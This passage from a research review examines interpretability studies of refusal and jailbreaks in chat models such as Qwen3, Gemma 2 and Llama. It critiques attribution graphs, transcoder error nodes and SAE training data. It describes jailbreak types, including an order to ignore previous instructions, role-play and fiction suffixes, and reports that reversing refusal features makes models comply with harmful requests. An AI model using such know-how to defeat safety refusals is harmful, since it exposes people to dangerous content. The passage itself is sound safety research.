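Zenity could explain some of the last steps before the refusal. It traced back from the difference between two possible first words, "Certainly" and "I", the word that began the refusal. A feature that promotes "I" had the strongest effect against "Certainly", and a feature labelled "regret" fed it. When Zenity reversed the effect of the "I" feature, the probability of "I" fell from 91.8 to 6.2 per cent and the model complied. The model also complied when Zenity reversed "regret". Two other features led to compliance only when Zenity changed both together, and another feature with a strong connection to the "I" feature had no effect.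 Zenity could therefore use the graph to find features that control the answer, but the size of an edge did not reliably predict the effect of changing a feature.

The graph explained less about why a few words about format turned a refusal into compliance. Features for lists and bullet points appeared in the second graph, but Qwen3-1.7B still complied when Zenity counteracted these features. Error nodes also contributed to the choice between "Certainly" and "I", and some of the effect of the added words may have passed through them.

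The Gemma graph contained features for cyber security and illegal activities even though Gemma complied. Zenity suggests monitoring such features to catch harmful conversations. These features show that the dictionary can represent the topic, but a feature for illegal activities could be just as active on a news report about fraud. Without a test on harmless text about the same subjects, it is unclear whether any of them specifically represents harmful requests.

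### The bridge feature

Zenity Labs' *Appendix* contains the clearest case of error nodes obstructing an explanation. It comes from the third prompt in the table, which included a refusal that Zenity had written as the model's earlier reply. The user then claimed to have permission for the request, and Qwen3-1.7B gave practical steps surrounded by disclaimers. The answer began with "I", so Zenity traced back from that word.

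The strongest contribution from any feature came from one that promotes "I" as the next word. Several features at the last token of the prompt fed this one, and some of those received input from a feature at a much earlier token. Zenity calls the earlier feature a bridge because it connects the early part of the conversation to the late part. The chain looks like this:

The "I" in the earlier refusal feeds into features for "I", which influence features at the last token through a bridge feature. The last-token features then feed into a feature that promotes "I" as the output.

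The bridge feature has no clear meaning. It receives input from two features for "I" and, in Zenity's description, "very significant" input from error nodes around the same word, so a reader can't tell what made it active.

Zenity tried to test the chain by amplifying parts of it. Amplifying the bridge feature turned the partly compliant answer into a strong refusal. Amplifying the features for "I", one step earlier, only added disclaimers, and amplifying them much further made the output unintelligible. One might expect a larger effect if those features were the main cause of the bridge feature's activity. Zenity suggests that the readable input was too small a part of the bridge feature's total input, and that error nodes supplied much of the rest. This is plausible, but the two interventions differed in strength, so their effects are not directly comparable.

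Zenity also cautions that changing the bridge feature can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that feature to reach it. The model may instead rely on something the transcoder missed, and the bridge feature may only correlate with it. Amplifying a feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream. If that vector points partly in the direction of refusal, the model will refuse more, whether or not it normally uses the feature to refuse. Zenity's test showed that amplifying the bridge feature can cause a refusal. To show that the earlier "I" acts through this feature, researchers would also need to change the "I" while holding the feature constant and find that the effect shrinks.

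A simpler problem is that the graph starts from the word "I", which was not a refusal here. Without any intervention, the answer began "I understand" and went on to comply in part. The graph shows why the model produced that word, but it shows much less about what determined the help it gave. Tracing back from a refusal direction, as Hanna and Ameisen propose, would have addressed that question more directly.

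### Where input features and output features fail to connect

Zenity saw the same difficulty in other graphs. Clear features in early layers and at early tokens mostly corresponded to the words of the prompt, and clear features in late layers at the last token promoted particular first words of the response. Zenity found a clear chain joining the two groups in some graphs but not in others. It calls the missing chains the main drawback of its analyses, because without them no one can tell which words of the prompt led to the refusal.

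The Haiku graph of the spelled-out request had a similar gap just before its harmful-request features. The two transcoders are very different, so it may not be a coincidence that both fail in the middle. However, the features at either end are also the easiest to recognise, because a researcher can compare them with a word in the prompt or output. Features in the middle may be present but hard to name, like the bridge feature.

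The gap could also come from losses that add up over several steps, even if no single feature is missing. In Zenity's graphs, error nodes supply between 13 and 21 per cent of the input at an average step, weighted by influence. A long chain loses some of its strength at each step, so the connection from a word in the prompt to the answer can become too weak to notice. Zenity attributes the gap to the quality of the transcoders and the lack of good methods for following long chains, rather than to an inherent limit of the method. Some of the connection may also run through the attention patterns, which these graphs hold fixed.

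The overall scores do not show which of these is right, because they average over everything that affected the output, including grammar and the format of the conversation. With a replacement score of 0.45, a refusal feature could get nearly all of its input from error nodes or almost none.

### Llama-2-7B-chat

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) took a more quantitative approach in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, using Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model from 2023. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and an attack, and compared the attribution graphs of the two prompts in each pair. The attacks included orders to ignore previous instructions, role-play, and gradual shifts from a harmless subject to a harmful one. Four attacks succeeded, all of which used gradual shifts.

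One of their experiments directly concerns error nodes. On 10 samples, they measured the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output with transcoders, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. They take this as evidence that error nodes are necessary for an accurate graph.

The first number isn't evidence of a good graph, because it is close to zero by construction, as it would be for any transcoder. The second number, 46.96, is more informative. If Wagle and colleagues calculated the divergence in the usual way, from the original model's distribution and with natural logarithms, a model that gave the same probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would score at most ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The transcoders alone would then do much worse than that model, because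 they give almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

The transcoders are very small, with 4,096 features each, the same as the number of dimensions in Llama-2-7B's residual stream. The Qwen3-4B transcoders have 64 features per dimension. Wagle and colleagues trained their transcoders on the chat model itself but don't say what text they used, so their results cannot help determine whether training on web text causes the errors.

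Their description of the transcoders' quality also contradicts their own table. The text claims that the transcoders explain over 98 per cent of the variance in every layer. In the table, only 4 of the 32 layers reach that level. The main graphs use just the first six layers:

| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 179.4 |
| 2 | 82.5% | 8.5 |
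| 3 | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 89.5% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 44.0% | 3.5 |

The transcoders at layers 3 and 5 are the two worst in the model. At layer 3, a graph has fewer than three features per token, and nearly four-fifths of the variance in the MLP's output is error.

The graphs are also narrower than those in the Haiku work. They connect a feature only to features at the same token in the next layer, so they cannot show information moving from the harmful words to the token where the answer begins. They stop at layer 5, although the paper's activation plots show harmful and harmless prompts separating more clearly at layer 15.

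### A correlation that depends on the layers

To study what they call path rerouting, Wagle and colleagues measured how much each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed in strength under the attack. Their main result is that the average change had a correlation of 0.461 with the attack's success (p = 0.010). They conclude that successful jailbreaks send the computation along different routes, leaving safety features active but without effect.

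With only four successes, this correlation depends heavily on a few prompts. The labels are also uncertain, because the quoted answers come from a 10-token window. Two of the four supposed successes begin in ways that would also fit a refusal, and one of these mentions being a responsible and ethical AI. Wagle and colleagues say longer outputs continue with technical content, but if even one or two labels were wrong, the correlation could be quite different.

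It also fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258) when they extended the graphs to layer 15, using the same prompts and transcoders. They attribute this to poor reconstruction in the added layers and say the original result came from layers that were consistently reconstructed accurately. But the original graphs already contained layers 3 and 5. The values for individual prompt pairs had a correlation of −0.059 between the original and extended graphs, so a pair with a lot of rerouting in one version was no more likely than any other to have a lot in the other version.

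In a larger test on 500 further pairs with unrelated subjects, the rerouting measure was exactly zero for every pair, although 42 of the attacks succeeded. Wagle and colleagues explain that the two graphs in each pair had no paths in common, which they treat as a limit on where the measure applies. But under their printed formula, a path that disappears completely should count as a change of about 1, so the code seems to measure something different.

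The paper also reports that attacks which suppressed more safety features were no more successful. However, it counts any feature as a suppressed safety feature if its activation falls by more than half between the harmless prompt and the attack, regardless of what the feature represents. A request for a cake recipe probably does not activate refusal features, so an attack would have none to suppress relative to that baseline. Testing whether a jailbreak suppresses refusal features requires comparing it with a plain harmful request that the model refuses.

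Finally, Wagle and colleagues tried to stop each of the four successful attacks by setting to zero the three features that had become most active under it. The model did not refuse in any of the four cases. They suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features that can substitute for one another. They may be right, but the same result could occur if the jailbreak worked through a simple mechanism. The three features accounted for only about 15 per cent of the new activation, and the researchers had chosen them by activation, not by effect on the answer. The transcoders also missed much of the computation in some layers.

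### The missing scores for ordinary prompts

These results don't show whether harmful prompts produce unusually large errors. That would require comparing them with scores for harmless prompts of similar length and format, from the same model and transcoder. Zenity doesn't report any scores for harmless prompts. Wagle and colleagues included a harmless prompt in every pair, but they report no replacement scores for either kind of prompt.

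Published replacement scores for ordinary prompts with the same Gemma 2 and Qwen3 transcoders are hard to find. However, they could be computed from the graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which used Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope transcoders to make 1,000 graphs from short Wikipedia passages in order to label groups of features automatically. These scores would be a useful start, but they would describe the base model continuing an encyclopedia article, which is very different from a chat model responding to several turns of conversation.

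He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, used a setup closer to Zenity's Gemma setup, tracing Gemma-2-2B-it with Gemma Scope transcoders as it wrote ordinary code. One of their measures is the ratio of influence from error nodes to influence from features, which they expect to be higher when a line of code is likely to be wrong. If they are right, error may also rise when a model is uncertain or a task is difficult. A jailbreak prompt that makes a model uncertain whether to comply might then have a low score for reasons largely unrelated to harm.

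Zenity's scores look low compared with those from some transcoders and normal compared with others. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of 0.77 for a short sentence about opposites in GPT-2. Across GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, it reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. Zenity's scores are far lower, but cross-layer transcoders tend to shorten paths, which raises the replacement score. The patent-text sentence that Ameisen and colleagues scored with single-layer transcoders reached only 0.37 for replacement and 0.78 for completeness. Although that sentence was harmless, its replacement score is within the range of Zenity's Qwen3 graphs and its completeness score is just below their range.

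Zenity expects that replacement scores may also fall as prompts become longer and less like the transcoders' training text. Its lowest score, 0.28, comes from a multi-turn conversation, but so does its highest, 0.60, which is from a different model.

If ordinary conversations with Qwen3-1.7B also scored about 0.3, the low scores would reflect how the transcoder handles conversations, or text in general, rather than anything specific to jailbreaks. If ordinary conversations scored 0.6, the next step would be to test plain harmful requests, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of the jailbreak's unusual form.

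## The case that training on web text is the cause

The simplest explanation for the error nodes is that the dictionaries learned from the wrong kind of text. Web pages often mention bombs, fraud and drugs, but they rarely contain a user asking an assistant for help with them. A dictionary trained on web pages would have features for these topics but no good feature for the request, so in a graph of a refusal the request would show up as error. If this is right, researchers could fix the problem fairly easily by training their dictionaries on conversations. The best evidence comes from an experiment with SAEs on a small chat model. Research on how dictionaries handle rare concepts explains why one might expect its result.

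### Why dictionaries leave out rare concepts

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training selects them by their effect on the average loss over all tokens in the training text. If a concept is present on a fraction p of the tokens, and a feature for it would lower the loss by g on each of those tokens, the feature would lower the average loss by p × g. Roughly, the dictionary will include the feature if this product is larger than the products for other candidate features.

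How much a feature adds to the average gain depends on the text, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a collection of web pages, general references to crime appear on 1 token in 10,000, and a feature for them gains 1 unit each time. The end of a harmful request appears on 1 token in 10 million, and a feature for it gains 20 units each time. The crime feature then adds 50 times as much to the average as the request feature. In a collection of chats where both appear on 1 token in 10,000, the request feature adds 20 times as much as the crime feature. Real features overlap, so their gains do not simply add up, but frequency matters in much the same way.

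Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested how the frequency of words in the training data affects whether an SAE covers them. They took a 16,384-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2B, trained on a collection of web pages, and trained two copies of it further. One copy continued on the whole collection. The other continued on 13.9 million tokens from the same collection that a search tool had picked out as related to physics, and it covered a much larger share of rare physics words. Both copies trained on web text, so the improvement came from making those words more frequent. They found a similar pattern for toxic language. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some feature promoted most, which is a fairly loose test of whether the SAE represents the concept.

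How rare can a concept be before a dictionary loses it? Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized chat model from Anthropic. They looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and those it hardly mentioned had none. In all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature was close to

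1 / (number of live features)

where a live feature is one that was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's features were live, so a concept had to appear about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Even the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all.

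This rule comes from single words with clear meanings, and the end of a harmful request is much more abstract. Templeton and colleagues also note that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader features can specify it together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together pick out New York City. They also could not tell whether the SAEs' training data or Sonnet's mattered. The two were similar, so a chemical element that rarely appears in the text might have no feature because Sonnet represents it poorly. Settling this requires an experiment that changes only the dictionary's training text.

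### Adding a missing topic

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic describe an informal experiment of this kind in the September 2024 *Circuits Updates*. They looked for features specific to biological weapons in their largest Sonnet SAE, which has 34 million features, and found few. The closest ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mix. Afterwards, the most important feature for predicting harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens, and another important one was about dispersing viral particles.

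Sonnet had not changed, so it must already have represented these narrower concepts, and the dictionary had merged them into broader ones or left them out. The frequency argument predicts this. But the post doesn't count features before and after, and the new features may partly reflect the style of the synthetic text. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a follow-up by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on classifiers for harmful prompts, found that adding such data improved results on every test set except the one labelled "human". The other sets were synthetic, so some of the benefit may be limited to synthetic text.

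Adding examples of a known gap takes much less computing power than trying to find every feature, but it only helps with gaps that someone has thought of. Templeton and colleagues think that finding all of Sonnet's features with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

### Two SAEs for the same chat model

Refusal is a useful known gap to test because Arditi and colleagues had already supplied a direction to compare features with. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report dated 7 November 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used that direction to test how much the training text matters. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, an Alibaba chat model with half a billion parameters and 24 layers. They chose layer 13, where they had found an effective refusal direction in earlier work. Both SAEs had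 32,768 features and the same training settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other from the chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

They put Qwen's chat template around both kinds of text, so that each passage from the Pile looked like a message from a user. This was sensible because Bricken and colleagues found that features work much better in classifiers when the SAE's training text has the same conversation markers as the model's. Both of Qwen's SAEs were trained on text with those markers, so a difference between them has to come from what the text was about or how people wrote it.

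As one would expect, each SAE did better on the kind of text it had learned from.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chats | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

On chats, the Pile SAE left 24.6 per cent of the variance unexplained and the chat SAE left 18.8 per cent. The Pile SAE's error was about 30 per cent larger, even though it had more active features to reduce it with. These averages come from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each. They also cover everything in a conversation, including recipes and computer code, so they are weak evidence about refusal.

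### Rebuilding the refusal direction

For a more specific test, Kissane and colleagues calculated the refusal direction r from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. They then passed the same activations through an SAE and took the difference of means again:

r̂ = mean SAE output on harmful instructions − mean SAE output on harmless instructions

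If the SAE preserves whatever distinguishes the two sets, r̂ will be close to r. The researchers compared them with two measures. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Relative error also takes length into account:

relative error = ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

If r̂ pointed in the same direction as r but was half as long, the cosine similarity would be 1 and the relative error would be 0.25.

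The relative error has a useful interpretation for anyone interested in error nodes. An activation is the sum of the SAE's output and its error, so subtracting r̂ from r leaves

r − r̂ = mean SAE error on harmful instructions − mean SAE error on harmless instructions

The measure therefore shows how much of the refusal direction ends up in the error. An error that is identical on every prompt would cancel out. Only error that differs between harmful and harmless requests remains, and this is the kind that could drive a refusal feature in an attribution graph.

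The chat SAE did much better than the Pile SAE on both measures, even though it used fewer active features. Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on the users' instructions alone, without any answers. It gave a closer reconstruction than the Pile SAE despite training on only 100 million tokens, a quarter as many. The advantage of chat data therefore doesn't depend on examples of an assistant refusing, at least for a direction measured at the end of the request.

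A good reconstruction may still be hard to interpret if it depends on many features. The r̂ of an SAE is a weighted sum of its decoder vectors, where each feature's weight is its mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean activation on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues kept the k features with the largest weights, then used linear regression to find new weights that brought the sum of their decoder vectors as close as possible to r. More than 32 features from the Pile SAE were needed to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The features with the largest weights are not necessarily the best combination, so choosing them another way might have reduced that number, but the gap is large.

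The two tests separate two ways a dictionary can fail. It can leave a concept out of its reconstruction, in which case the concept appears as error in a graph. It can also scatter the concept over dozens of features, each with a small effect and a name that has little to do with refusal, and then the concept may not appear as error at all. The Pile SAE had both problems. When researchers prune a graph built from such a dictionary, they may remove many of the features with small effects, and the remaining features will explain even less of the refusal.

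### The end of a harmful request

The features that differed most between harmful and harmless instructions suggest what the Pile SAE was missing. Kissane and colleagues labelled the top three features from each SAE based on the chat text that activated them most.

| SAE trained on | Harmful minus harmless | Where the feature was active |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | +1.55 | Template tokens at the end of a harmful request |
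| Chats | +0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| Chats | −0.79 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| The Pile | +1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of an assistant's answer |
| The Pile | +0.99 | Line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| The Pile | −0.84 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The chat SAE's features describe the decision simply, with two that activate on harmful requests and a third that activates on harmless ones. The Pile SAE also has a feature for the end of a harmless request, as expected, because nearly every passage in its training text ended like a harmless request once the template was around it. It has no equally clear feature for harmful requests. The researchers say their labels come from a shallow investigation, and someone else might describe the features differently.

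They also searched each SAE for the feature whose decoder vector was closest to r. In the chat SAE, it was the top feature in the table. In the Pile SAE, it was a feature outside the top three, with a much lower cosine similarity to r. This Pile feature often activated on harmful words, such as "bomb" or "terrorists", or on the words around them. Kissane and colleagues describe it as a coarse feature for references to harm, in contrast to the chat SAE's feature for the end of a harmful request.

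Kissane and colleagues also ablated each feature in turn and gave the model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. Ablating the chat SAE's feature, which had already looked better, reduced refusals more than ablating the Pile SAE's feature, and slightly more than ablating r itself. They measured only whether the model refused, and read a few of the answers to check that they were coherent. A model this small often answers harmful questions poorly even when it doesn't refuse, so without a separate safety score it is unclear how harmful the answers were.

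Kissane and colleagues explain the difference by frequency. They think harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general, so they would be a poor use of one of the SAE's only 32,768 features. They call this an intuition and did not count either kind of text. If the rule from *Scaling Monosemanticity* holds for an SAE this small, a concept has to appear about once in 33,000 tokens, or about 12,000 times in 400 million, to have an even chance of a feature. If the chat SAE's training text covered most of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, at around 400 tokens each, a harmful request in one conversation out of 80 would be enough. Text that reads like a request to an assistant seems very unlikely to be nearly that frequent in the Pile.

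A coarse feature of the same kind appeared in the much larger Sonnet SAEs, whose training text included no conversations in Sonnet's format. Templeton and colleagues found that a general harm feature contributed most to the word "cannot" in a refusal to explain how to make an illegal drug. The feature was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The SAE's features could therefore explain part of a refusal, but they did so by representing the subject of the request. A graph built from such features might well show the harmful subject and the refusal but leave much of the connection between them to error nodes. Some of Zenity's graphs look like this, although nobody has shown that training text is the reason.

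### Training text or training model

Zenity's Gemma graph probably had two mismatches, because its transcoders seem to have been trained on web text and on a base model. To find out which mismatch matters more, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one using the Pile and one using LMSYS-Chat-1M, so that they had all four combinations of model and text. They then tested each SAE on the chat model's refusal direction.

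The SAE trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the direction r better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, and it had a single feature closer to r than any in the other SAE. The base-model SAEs were about as good on their own kind of text as the chat-model SAEs, so general quality does not explain the difference. For this task, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model.

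An SAE can only learn directions that are present in its training activations. So if an SAE trained on the base model has a feature close to the chat model's refusal direction, the base model must already represent harmful and harmless requests somewhat differently along that direction. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that chat training creates the general concept of a harmful request in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Qwen, chat training may instead have strengthened an existing distinction and connected it to refusal. The web-text explanation works either way, because a concept that exists in the base model can still be too rare in web text to get its own feature.

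Kissane and colleagues cite a similar claim by McGrath, who found that SAEs for the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the most effective features for chat applications when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. McGrath also reported that training on a base model worked less well, so the choice of model has some effect.

### How far the result carries

Qwen1.5 0.5B is a very small model, and later work on Gemma found a smaller gap between the two kinds of training text. Having only one SAE for each combination of model and text also weakens the comparison, because SAEs trained on the same text can differ considerably. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small. Two SAEs with about 12,000 features each, trained on the same text from different random starting points, shared only about 55 per cent of their features. Whether an SAE has a good feature for harmful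 requests could therefore depend partly on luck.

The same experiments suggest that the training text matters more than luck. When only the text changed, the overlap fell to between 6 and 29 per cent. The highest figure was for the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections that one might expect to produce nearly the same dictionary. Kissane and colleagues' work provides a partial replication. Their SAE trained only on instructions and their SAE trained on the base model both had chat data, and both did better than the chat model's Pile SAE. It is unlikely that every SAE with chat data did better by luck.

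Their SAEs were also of an older type, which limits the number of active features by penalising the size of their activations. Anthropic found clear benefits from two newer designs, Gated and TopK SAEs. The older penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be, which is known as shrinkage, and this leaves part of each active feature in the error. When Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier for harmful biology prompts on an SAE's error alone, it did about as well as one trained on the features. They suspect shrinkage is the reason but did not test this. If they are right, some of the information in an error node may be about concepts the dictionary already has features for.

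Shrinkage affects both of Qwen's SAEs, so it does not obviously explain the difference between them. Training text also seems to matter for newer designs. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs, a newer type, on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At similar numbers of active features, these SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than Gemma Scope's general SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models and layer.

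If a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the original activation, the dictionary has probably missed some directions that a feature could represent. Less of the error was predictable for the medical SAEs than for the general ones, which suggests that the medical SAEs captured directions the general ones missed. But some of the improvement may come from the medical text's uniform format, which makes it easier to reconstruct. No one has reported the same analysis for harmful requests.

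Even for Qwen, the evidence does not show that a lack of harmful requests is the cause. LMSYS-Chat-1M differs from the Pile in almost every respect, including message length, tone and the fact that people are asking for something. An SAE trained on the chat data might represent refusal well because it learned how requests work in general. One could test this by training another SAE on the chat data with the harmful requests removed. If it represented refusal as badly as the Pile SAE, the frequency of harmful requests would be the likely reason for the difference. The biological weapons experiment comes closer to such a test because it added text on a single topic, but it did not measure refusal.

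How researchers prepare the conversations can also matter. They usually join unrelated texts into long blocks, so a token can attend to text from a different conversation. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for chat models that processes the training examples in sequence, which lowered a logarithmic measure of reconstruction error from 5.20 to 0.65. Some of the error in a dictionary for a chat model may therefore come from how the training text was put together, regardless of its content.

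An alternative to changing the training text is to use a wider dictionary. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on a base model's pretraining text, to study chats. By the rule above, a concept would need to appear about once in 2 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a feature in an SAE of that size, if all its features were live. It is unknown whether harmful requests are that common in web text. Training only on examples of refusal might make the SAE split a few concepts into many overly specific features, according to a reply in the comments on the Qwen work.

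The largest step in this argument is from SAEs to transcoders. Kissane and colleagues did not build any attribution graphs. The frequency argument should apply to transcoders, because their training also minimises an average over tokens. One Anthropic training recipe covers both, and initialises the encoder weights differently when the input and the target differ. But a transcoder has to reproduce what each MLP adds to the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, whereas an SAE only has to describe a residual stream that already contains this distinction. If attention adds most of this distinction in a given layer, a transcoder trained on web text could be adequate for that layer. If the MLP adds most of it, and does so only for kinds of requests that are missing from the training text, the transcoder could fail more badly than the SAE did.

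In the Haiku refusal case, the transcoder was also trained on conversations, so this view holds only if spelled-out requests were too rare in them. By the rule from the Sonnet SAEs, if all 30 million of the transcoder's features were live, a concept would need to appear roughly once in 30 million tokens, or about 500 times in the 16 billion tokens on which Anthropic trained it. The true threshold is probably higher, because some features are likely to be dead and the rest are spread across many layers. A few hundred examples of spelled-out requests could therefore have been too few, even if Haiku itself had learned to recognise such requests during its own training.

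## The case that dictionaries trained on web text already contain the refusal features

Pretraining exposes a language model to text about crime, danger and warnings before chat training teaches it to refuse. Chat training may therefore produce refusals mostly by reusing concepts the model already has. If so, a dictionary trained on the base model and web text should already contain the features involved in refusal, even if people have labelled them as something else. Experiments on several open models support this view, but they show less about how much of a refusal those features explain.

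### The refusal direction before chat training

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in base models, even though base models don't refuse harmful requests. They took this direction from a chat model and measured its cosine similarity with the activations of the corresponding base model at the end of an instruction. In the four pairs of models they examined, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They concluded that chat training repurposes an existing direction.

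This doesn't mean the base model has a concept of refusing. The two sets of instructions differ in subject, so r probably includes some of the difference between, say, text about weapons and text about cooking. A base model has to represent that difference to predict text well.

If chat training changes the activations only a little, a dictionary trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). They replaced a chat model's activations in a middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on the chat model.

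Prediction loss can understate how much worse a transferred SAE reconstructs activations, though. On Mistral's chat model, the base model's SAE raised the loss by 0.10 and the chat model's own SAE raised it by 0.08, but they explained 60.9 and 69.2 per cent of the variance in the activations, respectively. The base model's SAE therefore left about a quarter more variance unexplained. Transfer also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. On the other models, it failed for a small number of activations with unusually large norms, such as those at the token that marks the start of every text.

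### Harm features and refusal features

These averages don't show whether a base model's SAE captures refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) looks for refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It uses SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, that were trained on the residual streams of the base models.

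The researchers began with the refusal direction and, in each layer, kept the few features whose decoder vectors were closest to it. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the choice between "I", the usual first word of a refusal, and the word the model produced with the refusal direction removed. For each request, they selected a small set of features with the largest effects. When they reversed the effect of these features, both models complied with many harmful requests from three public benchmarks.

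Without the initial filter, the estimate for Gemma often picked out features for creativity or programming syntax, and changing those had little effect on refusal. Yeo and colleagues chose the features using the same requests they tested on, because they wanted to know whether refusal features exist, not whether a fixed list would work on new requests.

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search on seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, to separate recognising harm from refusing. They called the features that appeared in the sets for all seven categories refusal features, and the rest harm features. Gemma had seven refusal features and Llama had ten. Reversing the refusal features led to more compliance than reversing the harm features, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request.

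The labels of the refusal features, generated from texts that activate them, are mostly about caution, safety or approval. Text that activated Llama's features included a warning to proceed with extreme caution and a remark that only a specialist should perform a procedure. Such labels would be expected if the model had learned a concept of caution from web text and chat training had adapted it for refusals. A researcher who searched the dictionary for a feature labelled "refusal" might miss them.

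Yeo and colleagues then tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. They reversed the harm features and measured the refusal features on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, where the refusal features are most active. As a control, they repeated this with random feature sets 100 times as large.

| Model | Features reversed | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
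|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm features | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random features | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm features | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random features | 19% | 0.04 |

The harm features clearly matter more than random ones. However, both the harm and refusal features passed the initial filter, so their decoder vectors point partly along the refusal direction. Their average cosine similarities with it were 0.19 and 0.23, whereas random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. Reversing a harm feature therefore directly subtracts some of the refusal direction. This could lower the refusal features' activations even if the model doesn't normally use the harm features to activate them. A better control would use features that are as close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

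### What jailbreaks did to these features

Yeo and colleagues next used the two groups of features to study jailbreaks that rephrase a harmful request to make it look harmless. They took these attacks from the public WildJailbreak dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as an openly harmful request. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the rewritten request (38 per cent for Gemma and 42 per cent for Llama). The table shows how much less active the features were on the attack than on the rewritten request.

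| Model | Result of the attack | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | 10% | 5% |

The harm features are more informative than the refusal features, which were bound to be less active when the model complied because the search had selected them for their effect on refusing. In Llama, the harm features' activity fell by only 10 per cent even when the attack succeeded. Llama therefore seems to have still represented most of the harm in the request, and the attack seems to have mainly affected a later step. In Gemma, the attacks weakened both groups of features. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the rephrased attacks replace harmful verbs, and many SAE features respond to particular words.

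Another type of attack leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, such as one that frames the request as fiction. The full suffixes reduced the refusal features by 72 per cent in Gemma and 35 per cent in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word of the suffix caused most of the reduction. Once that word was in the prompt, reversing the harm features had little further effect, perhaps because the word had already weakened their influence on refusal.

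These experiments support the claim that SAEs for base models contain useful features for both refusals and jailbreaks. They also suggest that, in Llama, the important change happens between recognising harm and refusing, which is roughly where Zenity's graphs often lost the connection. But Yeo and colleagues don't report how active the refusal features would have been without the SAE's error, so it is unclear whether the attacks worked through features, error or both.

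### A quarter of the refusal direction

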